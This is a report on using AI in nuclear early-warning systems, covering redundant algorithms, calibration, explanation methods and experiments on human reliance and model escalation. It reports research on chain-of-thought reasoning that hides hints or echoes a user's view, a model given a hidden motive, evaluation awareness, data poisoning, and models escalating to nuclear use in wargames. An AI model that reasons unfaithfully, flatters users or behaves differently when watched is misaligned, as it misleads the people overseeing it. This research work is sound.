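The Future of Life Institute suggests using a pair of algorithms as a fail-safe, which would offer some protection against a quirk that one model picked up from its data. But their agreement strongly confirms a warning only if they almost never make the same mistake, and they could share mistakes for several reasons.

Two algorithms might use data from the same sensor. If two had been connected to the Soviet satellite in 1983, both would have received the same signal from sunlight reflected off clouds. They might have interpreted it differently, but neither would have had data from another angle.

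The two models' training data might also come from the same source. Su and colleagues describe a widespread concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to train AI systems effectively. No country has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so both development teams would have to rely on missile tests, space launches and simulations. If one simulator produced both datasets, any mistake in how it depicts a missile plume or a Soviet-style salvo could end up in both models. The institute itself warns that AI systems may behave unpredictably when reality differs from their training data.

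An enemy could also deceive both the algorithm and the second source. Horowitz and colleagues explained in 2019 that specially designed inputs can make a neural network misidentify false data with high confidence, and that attackers can poison the data from which a model learns. The neural networks then in wide use shared the first weakness, so if both sources rely on such networks, a decoy designed for one might well fool the other.

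Engineers can at least measure part of the overlap by running both algorithms on recordings of quiet periods and counting the false alarms that coincide. They would have plenty of material. Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and 147 more about possible threats to North America. But engineers would need a very large number of false alarms to prove that the algorithms share only one in a thousand, and recordings of quiet periods don't include the deceptions an enemy is saving for a war.

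A second algorithm is useful alongside a second sensor but is a poor replacement for one. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, expects AI to help most in narrow functions with built-in redundancy and human oversight. Rule-based software that reads radar data on separate computers would probably be a better check on a neural network that reads infrared images than another neural network would be.

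A warning can be false even when every sensor works correctly, because a missile launch is not always an attack. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands during a training exercise, and the early track of one was consistent with an impact in the United States. A satellite and a radar could both have reported that missile correctly. In such a case, officers need a different kind of source, such as advance notice of the exercise or intelligence about what the rest of the Soviet forces are doing.

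### Setting the threshold

Every warning system raises an alarm at some threshold of evidence. Lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks (false negatives) but increases false alarms (false positives). Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem", because the satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without flooding the command posts with irrelevant detections.

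According to the instruction that Hayes analysed, the rate of false reports can be adjusted but not reduced to zero, and the acceptable rate depends on the user. Commanders in a war zone may have very little time before a short-range missile lands, so they accept more false reports to get faster warning. Warning of a strategic attack on North America has to be unambiguous. The same satellites serve both purposes, and a machine-learning model tuned for regional commanders would raise far too many alarms for nuclear use.

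The second-source rule also changes the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. With the invented numbers above, a state that waits for both sources to give a warning would miss about 2% of attacks instead of 1%. A state that acts on a warning from either source would miss only 0.01%, but its false alarms would double to 0.2% of quiet windows. Governments that fear a disarming first strike may prefer to act on either warning, particularly if they plan to launch on warning. A rule that requires a second source but does not specify how to combine the two would allow both approaches.

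### When a confidence level can be trusted

A warning system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its warnings are real. For example, about nine in ten of the warnings it rates at 90% should be real. If the system isn't calibrated, an officer can't use its probabilities to decide how much further checking a warning needs.

High confidence can also refer to whether a radar is tracking something real rather than whether an attack has begun. During the October 1979 alarm, Odom heard NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. A few weeks earlier, another radar had accurately reported a track with high confidence, but the object was space debris.

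A machine-learning model can also overstate the chance of an attack because of the mix of examples it was trained on. Developers often use similar numbers of each kind, because a model would learn little from a dataset with one attack in every 100,000 cases. Suppose half the training examples are attacks. A model that learned this mix perfectly would put the chance of attack after the single alarm in the earlier example at 99.9%, although the true chance in service is about 1%. Engineers could correct the figure if they knew how rare attacks are, but nobody knows that. If the true starting chance is ten times higher than the assumed 1 in 100,000, the same alarm implies about a 9% chance of attack, and if it is ten times lower, about 0.1%.

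Data are plentiful for only part of the calculation. Years of peacetime operation show how often a system gives false alarms. Missile tests and space launches show how well it detects rockets, but not how well it would detect an attack an enemy had tried to disguise. There is no data to show whether a warning rated at 90% is right nine times in ten, because no warning of a nuclear attack has ever been true. An "87% chance of attack" on an officer's screen would therefore be more precise than anyone can justify. The screen would be more useful if it showed which sensors have detected something, which have detected nothing, and which could not have seen the missiles yet.

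## What an explanation of a machine's warning can contain

An officer cannot tell from a list of the sensors that have detected something why the software rates their readings as an attack. An explanation needs to contain more than this list, and how much more depends on who will read it and how long that person has.

### Who needs an explanation

Warning officers have about three minutes to report, so they can spare only seconds to read an explanation. They mainly need a reason to trust or doubt this particular alarm. A line such as "infrared only; radar coverage begins in six minutes" might be enough.

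The president has seven minutes at best, and needs to know what an assessment assumes and what would change it. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article on the ethics of AI advice in nuclear crises, opens with an imaginary adviser, Prometheus, that recommends a tactical nuclear demonstration strike. The strike's predicted deterrent effect is 73.7% and its escalation risk is 14.2%, and nobody in the room asks where either figure came from. The article recommends that anyone authorized to engage targets should know an AI system's limits as well as those of human colleagues. Leaders would have to learn most of this in training, because a crisis leaves no time for it.

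A certifier, who decides whether the system may enter service, has months to study how the model behaves over thousands of inputs. After an event, an investigator needs the inputs, the model version and a copy of what the screen showed. Testers could not reproduce the exact failure of November 1979, which is a good reason to store all of this automatically.

Even a short explanation can suit its reader. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of the public alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" It omits the reasons for expecting a tornado, but people understand it and act quickly. An engineer looking for a fault would need pages of detail and a way to ask further questions. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could hold a conversation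 about its own output. Chatbots now do so routinely, although their explanations may not describe what produced the output.

### NIST's four principles

The NIST report sets out four principles for systems that are meant to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output.
- Meaningful: the intended readers understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
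- Knowledge limits: the system operates only in conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough.

The first principle sets no quality standard for explanations. A screen that showed "threat pattern matched" after every alarm would satisfy it, and probably the second principle too. The P5 framework's clause that decisions should be "explainable to human operators" has the same weakness, because it does not clearly rule out an explanation that is easy to follow but false. The third principle rules this out by requiring what researchers call a faithful explanation, one that reports what caused the output.

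An explanation can be faithful to how a system reached its answer even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a system reports that its score rose because of a bright moving spot above a missile field, and the spot was sunlight on a cloud. The warning is false, but the explanation is accurate and gives the officer something to check. An unfaithful explanation might cite the radar instead and send the officer to the wrong sensor.

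Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that making an explanation accurate can conflict with making it meaningful to its reader. A printout of every calculation in a neural network would be accurate but useless to an officer, and any sentence short enough to read during an alert leaves something out.

### Models simple enough to read

Some models require no separate explanation. A small decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the readings, and an officer can follow the path to the answer. An explainable boosting machine, developed by Microsoft researchers, calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up to produce a score. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), those contributions are an exact account of each prediction.

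A model that adds up scores can still mislead if the scores come from a system whose reasoning the officer cannot inspect. One line of the sum might be "plume match: 0.9", which a neural network produced from an infrared image. The officer could check the addition but not how the network arrived at the largest term.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot read, so engineers have to explain it from the outside. Feature attribution assigns each part of an input a share of the credit for the model's score. One common method, LIME, alters the input slightly many times, records the black box's output each time, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model may not work the way the black box does. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) calls such an account a "how-possibly explanation", meaning it describes one way the black box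 might work.

The explanation software can also contain mistakes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that reading the first entry in LIME's output, the obvious choice, reversed the sign of every local explanation. The researchers caught the error during development. Their software now tests LIME on a black box whose score is known to rise with one input, and checks that the explanation has the right sign. On a warning screen, the same mistake would make the radar appear to have lowered the score when it had raised it.

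Another widely used method, SHAP, builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the contributors. In an invented example, a warning model has three inputs: infrared (I), radar (R) and context (C), such as reports that an adversary has raised its alert level. The model's score is 0 with no inputs, 0.4 with infrared alone, 0.3 with radar alone and 0 with context alone. It is 0.9 with infrared and radar, 0.5 with infrared and context, 0.3 with radar and context, and 1.0 with all three.

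How much an input adds depends on which inputs are already present. Radar adds 0.3 if it comes first, but 0.5 if infrared is already present. An input's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across every possible order of the inputs.

| Order of inputs | Infrared adds | Radar adds | Context adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, R, C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| I, C, R | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| R, I, C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
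| R, C, I | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C, I, R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C, R, I | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The general formula for the share of input *i* is:

φ(i) = sum over every set S without i of: [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and v(S) is the score when the model has only those inputs. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. For infrared, the formula gives ⅓ × 0.4 + ⅙ × 0.6 + ⅙ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 0.7 = 0.55.

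The three shares add up to the full score of 1.0. They show that infrared drove the alarm more than radar did, but not whether the infrared signal was sunlight, because a cloud and a rocket that produced the same reading would have identical shares.

The shares also do not show how the inputs work together. A model that simply added 0.55 for infrared, 0.40 for radar and 0.05 for context would have the same Shapley values. Suppose both models sound an alarm when the score exceeds 0.5. The adding model would sound it on infrared alone, but the model in the table would not, because it gives infrared alone a score of only 0.4. An officer could not tell from the shares whether the alarm depended on two sensors.

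A network built for three inputs can't run with one missing, so engineers have to substitute a value, such as a reading from a quiet day, and the shares depend on the value they choose. The number of combinations to score also doubles with each added input, from 8 for three inputs to more than a million for twenty. For a system like Pathfinder, with over 300 sensors, software could only estimate the shares or calculate them for groups of sensors.

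### Heat maps, counterfactuals and similar cases

A heat map is an attribution for images. Software colours the areas of the image that most influenced the model's output. The radiologists in the knee-scan experiment saw maps of this kind. A heat map shows only where the model found its evidence, not whether brightness, shape or movement mattered. On an infrared image, it might highlight a bright spot above a missile field. This looks reassuring because a launch would appear there, but the map would also highlight sunlight in the same place.

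A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the current input that would have led to a different output. Phillips and colleagues give the example that if you had arrived 15 minutes earlier, you would have caught the train. In the invented warning model, the screen could show that without the radar track the score would have been 0.5 and no alarm would have sounded. This explanation is short and directs the officer to something specific. It also answers the question that the Shapley shares left open.

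Counterfactuals mislead when the software shows only one of several. In the example, removing infrared would also have silenced the alarm, so an officer who saw only the radar line might check the wrong sensor. A tool that searches for the smallest change may suggest one that is physically impossible, such as a missile flying the same path at half its actual speed. A list of changes that would silence an alarm would also be very useful to an enemy. Phillips and colleagues caution that explanations in general can expose a system's weak points.

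Software can also search an archive for the past readings most similar to the new one and show what each turned out to be. Officers would probably find this natural, since they already compare new alarms with old ones. But the archive contains no real nuclear attack, so every match will be a false alarm, a test, a space launch or a simulation, and the tool could make a real attack look harmless.

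The effect of a match also depends on how the archive labels its cases. A close match to the test scenario of November 1979 would have made the false alarm more convincing if the archive had listed the scenario as "massive submarine attack", but would have exposed the error at once if it had been listed as "NORAD test software".

### Stated limits and records of origin

A confidence figure is the model's raw score presented as a probability. As the last section explained, nobody can check such a figure against real attacks. A statement that the system cannot answer is more useful, and NIST's fourth principle calls for one. Phillips and colleagues distinguish two such cases, using the example of software that identifies birds. Someone may give it a picture of an apple, which is outside its subject, or of a bird too blurred to identify.

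A warning system should report poor image quality and unfamiliar objects separately, because they call for different responses. If the image is poor, an officer can wait for a better one. If the object resembles nothing in the training data, a sharper image may not help, and the officer should rely on other sources. A confidence score is not enough to identify unfamiliar objects, because a neural network can be highly confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Engineers have to add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, though that check can also fail.

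Records of data origin list where the training data came from, who changed it and which version of the model was trained on it. Officers have no use for them during an alert. Certifiers could use them to discover that two supposedly independent algorithms were trained on data from the same simulator, and investigators could use them to trace poisoned data to its supplier. But even a complete and accurate record shows only what the model was exposed to, so it would not reveal that a network had come to associate launches with, for example, a particular time of day.

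### What a language model writes about its own answer

A language model can produce an explanation that seems more complete than any of these and reads like an analyst's memo. Given a prompt, such as a set of sensor reports and a question, it writes out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before its answer.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which this text can be unfaithful, and a test for each:

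- The answer may come first, with reasons made up to fit it. Testers plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions it.
- The model may need the extra computation that writing allows, although the words do not describe that computation. Testers alter or remove parts of the text and check whether the answers get worse.
- The text may carry hidden information in its choice or order of words. Testers paraphrase it and check whether performance drops.

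No single test detects all three. The first has the most quantitative results. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with hints added to the prompts. When a hint changed the answer, the model's text acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier tests found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates are approximate, because three ways of scoring the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

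Young found that when the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the models acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. A colonel who typed "this looks like an attack to me" might therefore get back his own opinion, presented as an analysis of the satellite data. Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an officer who saw just the final answer would usually miss them.

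Training can make a model's explanations more faithful to how it reached its answers. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a model that changed its answer to a question about everyday morality to match the user's view, without saying so. After the training, the model first argued for the opposite answer in its reasoning, then said it was deferring to the user.

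Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a more practical test. If an explanation is faithful, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They took descriptions of, for example, heart patients, and had 18 models give a diagnosis and a reason. Other models then predicted the diagnosis for a patient who differed in at most two details, first without the reason and then with it. The measure is:

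gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for instance, it removes 30% of the errors (0.09 ÷ 0.30), so the gain is 30%. The actual gains were 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's own explanation contains some information about how that model decides.

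However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' sexes, it chose to swerve. In a warning centre, an explanation like that would be worse than no explanation, because it would teach the officer a rule that the system does not follow.

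This test covers a property that officers need, since they want to know whether a slightly different object would also have set off the alarm. But it measures prediction, not cause, and it used simple questions with two possible answers. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), researchers edited details of scenarios in which four models decided whether to halt a deployment. The models' stated reasons left out some details that changed the decision and stressed others that had little influence.

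More capable models have not clearly become more transparent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning was still legible. Anthropic's own scores show that its more powerful models produce less unfaithful reasoning, though they still produce some. None of the three companies publishes results for a full set of faithfulness tests, so their models are hard to compare.

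Even a faithful text might not help the person who reads it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied three models in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* and found evidence for treating faithfulness and monitorability as separate properties. On questions about software vulnerabilities, they found internal signals that influenced the output, but a monitor that had the correct answers did no better than always guessing the most common result. On factual questions with a hint from an authority, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis did not isolate a compact cause.

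### What researchers can recover from inside a model

Interpretability researchers study a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Researchers can find activation patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, trace the connected parts of a network that perform some specific tasks, and change a model's behaviour by intervening on those parts. But many behaviours remain unexplained, and the methods are costly on the largest models and often work less well on unfamiliar inputs.

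Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning a model's activations directly into text. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic tried the method on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Auditors found the motive less than 3% of the time without the method and only 12% to 15% of the time with it.

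On 26% of problems in a standard coding test, descriptions produced by the same method indicated that Claude had registered that it was being evaluated, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In another test the figure was 16%, although the model's written reasoning never mentioned being evaluated. If a warning model can tell an exercise from a real alert, its good behaviour in exercises is weaker evidence for certifiers of military systems than it appears.

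These descriptions can be wrong. Some contained invented details about the prompt, and errors about the model's internal reasoning are harder to catch, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. Each activation also takes hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) to describe. This process suits a certifier or an investigator, but not an officer in the middle of an alert.

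An inspection that finds no deceptive mechanism in a network is weak evidence that the network has none. Researchers often study a simpler model that imitates the network, and Barez and colleagues point out that failing to find a deceptive mechanism in the imitation does not prove that the original has none. They also note that researchers built most current inspection tools for transformers, the networks behind language models, and have done few large studies of modern convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. A state that used a convolutional network to read infrared images would have fewer tools for inspecting it.

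### Whether explainability costs accuracy

Armed forces might accept an opaque model because they believe a readable one would miss attacks. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that readability and accuracy generally trade off. According to Phillips and colleagues, she holds that developers should not use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions unless they can prove that no readable model is equally accurate.

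Her best evidence comes from data in tables. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts how Hoadley, who worked on credit-scoring models, tried many ways of making them more complex without improving their performance on test data. Models with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed equally well. Other researchers have found small differences. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the black box scored 0.917 and a readable model 0.900 on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Out of 1,000 such pairs, the black box would rank 17 more correctly.

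AUC is a poor guide for nuclear warning because it averages over all possible alarm thresholds, while a warning system has to use one that makes false alarms extremely rare. In the last section's example, an alarm multiplied the odds of an attack by 990. If a readable model detected 98% of attacks instead of 99%, with the same rate of false alarms, the multiplier would fall only to 980. If it still detected 99% but raised false alarms from 0.1% to 0.2% of quiet windows, the multiplier would halve to 495. A claim that the black box is "more accurate" is therefore of little use until someone specifies which errors it avoids.

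Readable models have other drawbacks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the simplest models took significantly longer to train. No method was consistently best on tasks that sort cases into classes, as a warning system does. The study did not include black boxes, so its results can't settle the dispute. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* adds that matching a black box's accuracy takes a lot of expert work. A nuclear-armed state can supply both the computing time and the experts.

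Images are a harder case. *Transparent AI* (2025) suggests that the gap may be larger for data with many dimensions and subtle patterns, and infrared images fit that description. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) covers a compromise in which hybrid models handle simple inputs with readable rules and pass difficult ones to a black box. But in warning, an officer most needs an explanation for the strange cases, which would go to the black box. With a hybrid, the screen could at least show that the readable rules had not been enough.

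The evidence better supports using a neural network to analyse the images, if it is more accurate at that, and a readable model to combine its result with the radar and other sources. Combining them involves only a few numbers, and there is little evidence that using a readable model for this step reduces accuracy much. The officer would see exactly how much the alarm depended on the neural network, whose reasoning nobody can read.

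### A requirement that someone could test

Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations of a model's internals by whether they are faithful, complete, stable, supported by causal tests and understandable to people. A requirement for warning software could turn these criteria and NIST's principles into pass-or-fail tests. The draft below is an illustration with placeholder numbers, and no government has proposed it. It would apply to any learned model whose output reaches a warning officer.

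1. Within five seconds of an alert, the screen shows which sensors have detected the object, which have detected nothing, and which could not have detected it yet.
2. The screen shows the model's score, and what the score would be without each sensor in turn. When testers rerun the model on the stored data, every figure matches to within 0.01.
3. Testers prepare 1,000 cases in which they know which input changed the score. The explanation identifies that input in at least 990.
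4. Testers feed in 1,000 inputs of kinds that the training data does not contain. In at least 990 cases the screen shows "outside tested conditions" instead of a score.
5. After ten seconds with the screen, at least 95 out of 100 trained officers can correctly state which sensors the alarm depends on.
6. The system stores the inputs, the version of the model, the origin of its training data and an image of the screen. A team that did not build the system can reproduce the score from this record.
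7. The screen shows a language model's text as a reason only if the text also passes the third test.

Even a black box could meet the second clause, which only requires running the model again. The seventh clause would probably keep language models' explanations off the screen for now, because the best model in Young's experiment acknowledged the hint 89.9% of the time, well short of 99%. The fifth clause tests whether officers understand the screen, which is easier to establish than whether the screen improves their decisions. A government could publish the whole requirement without showing a rival any of its software.

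The fourth clause is the hardest to satisfy honestly. Testers can try only the unfamiliar inputs they think of, and an enemy will look for others. The Future of Life Institute says the results may then be "unexplainable" as well as unpredictable. The explanation could therefore fail at the same time as the warning, so officers would still need their separate sensor displays.

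## Experiments on people and language models in crisis decisions

An explanation protects against a false warning only if the officer who reads it rejects the warning. Researchers have measured how often people reject a machine's wrong advice, but they mostly tested members of the public, students, cadets and doctors. Other researchers have put language models in the role of a leader in a crisis and recorded the models' choices.

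People can trust a machine's advice too much or too little, and both mistakes have led to deaths. In 2003, crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries trusted incorrect automatic classifications and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a review for civil nuclear safety, treats this as a case of automation bias that training had encouraged. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it came from a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

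### Nine countries and a military academy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment on automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. Participants had seven or ten seconds to compare its wings and tail with a guide. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether its advice was right.

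Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for those with the least, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course on AI might therefore make an officer rely more on AI advice.

These rates include changes for the better as well as for the worse. In practice rounds, participants had identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested adviser. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily advice sways people than of how often it misleads people who are good at the task.

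Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the original sample who were of similar age and had been to university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
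| Rounds in which participants switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Even that row understates how often wrong advice changed a right answer to a wrong one, because there were only two possible answers and participants whose first answer was wrong already agreed with the wrong advice. Practice scores suggest that wrong advice overturned roughly 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's.

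Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they cannot prove it, because the two surveys were three years apart and the cadets had chosen a military career.

Their other main result, that both groups rejected correct advice in 44% to 45% of rounds, is doubtful. They write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they counted 516. But with 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would have been only about 524 rounds with any AI advice. The advice was right half the time, at random, so it can have contradicted the cadets in only about half of those rounds. Many of the "rejections" were probably cases in which the cadet and the AI already agreed.

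The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues consider this good judgement, and in a well-run military it would be. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. How safely officers can rely on such a description depends on the quality of the testing behind it.

Identifying an aircraft from a picture is very different from nuclear warning. The cadets were earning a tiny course bonus, and they received wrong advice half the time. Crews have far less reason to doubt a warning system that has worked for years, and a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are consistently accurate. The experiment also tested only whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they would notice an attack that the software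 had missed.

### Whether the pair beats its better member

Human review could still be worthwhile if it improved results overall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The difference was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to lose accuracy on decision tasks and did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

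People and the AI together did better than either alone when people were the better of the two. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong times.

Judging whether an attack is under way is a decision task, so the result is discouraging for human review. If software became better than officers at reading sensor data, leaving the officers out would give higher average accuracy. But average accuracy is a poor guide to how officers would handle a rare false alarm, especially if they have separate sensor data to consult, as they did in 1979 and 1980.

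More recent medical results are better, partly because the studies make an easier comparison. Stein describes a randomised trial in which doctors assessed patients with chest pain. Help from GPT-4 raised their accuracy from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. The trial compared assisted doctors with unassisted ones, so it doesn't show that assisted doctors beat GPT-4 alone. A human–machine pair can still outperform both of its members, as in the electrocardiogram experiment by Cabitza and colleagues.

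### When explanations help people catch errors

Several experiments have found that explanations do little to protect people from wrong advice. In one that Stein reviews, clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients from written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points without an explanation and 9.1 points with one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

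Explanations can also make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. People also over-relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them more money.

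Much of the difference is probably due to how much work it takes to check an explanation. Someone who is shown a route through a maze can check it for walls far faster than they could solve the maze. A doctor who is told which symptom mattered most still has to make the diagnosis again to find out whether the AI was right. An officer can check "no radar track" by glancing at the radar display, but checking "the pattern resembles a first strike" would mean repeating the analysis, which there is no time to do in an alert.

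An experiment with air traffic controllers shows that an explanation's popularity may prove little. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested 11 experienced controllers and 10 trainees in a simulator in Toulouse. An algorithm proposed new routes for aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. One display showed only the proposed solution. The other added a heat map of the routes the algorithm had tried, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red. Controllers could use this map to see what would happen if an aircraft turned the other way, which a heat map of the pixels that influenced a neural network would not show.

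With the heat map rather than the plain display, brain-wave recordings indicated a lower mental workload, and participants were more willing to use the tool. Both effects were small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.034 and 0.048). The type of display accounted for less than 2% of the variation in workload and about 7% of the variation in willingness. Participants did not think the heat map would improve their work any more than the plain display would.

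Cartocci and colleagues did not measure whether controllers caught bad advice, so a lower workload could mean either that controllers understood the proposal faster or that they checked it less. In interviews, experts preferred the plain display and worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hide critical information. Participants thought the heat map would be more useful for training and planning than for live traffic. These views support giving nuclear warning officers only a short explanation during an alert.

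### What language models choose in simulated crises

The advice itself might also make war more likely. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run invented nations in a wargame. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, but similar behaviour has appeared since.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and occasionally a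 simulated accident replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one.

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation or went beyond it.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

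Each model played a side only 14 times, so a single event changes a figure by about seven percentage points. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, and a model deliberately chose the only other one. The figures for tactical nuclear use may also be somewhat too high, because a model that threatened a strategic strike without first using tactical weapons would still be counted.

In 95% of Payne's games, both sides made nuclear signals, which could be as mild as putting forces on alert. AI Frontiers repeats the popular summary that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", which is misleading because Payne's percentages refer to whole games, not individual decisions.

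GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, but the pattern is worrying for any advice a model gives under launch on warning. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

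The game may have encouraged this because every contest ended with a winner, whereas a real leader might welcome a draw. No humans played, so the results can't show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. For each scenario, eight models had to choose from a fixed list of actions to recommend for a named country. In the escalation scenarios, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose actual use in less than 2% of answers.

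The length of Payne's games can explain part of the gap between the two studies. The games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, independent of the other turns, it would use a nuclear weapon at least once in about 28% of such games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the opponent's escalation and the pressure to win. A low rate of nuclear use on single questions is therefore weak evidence that a model would be safe to consult throughout a long crisis.

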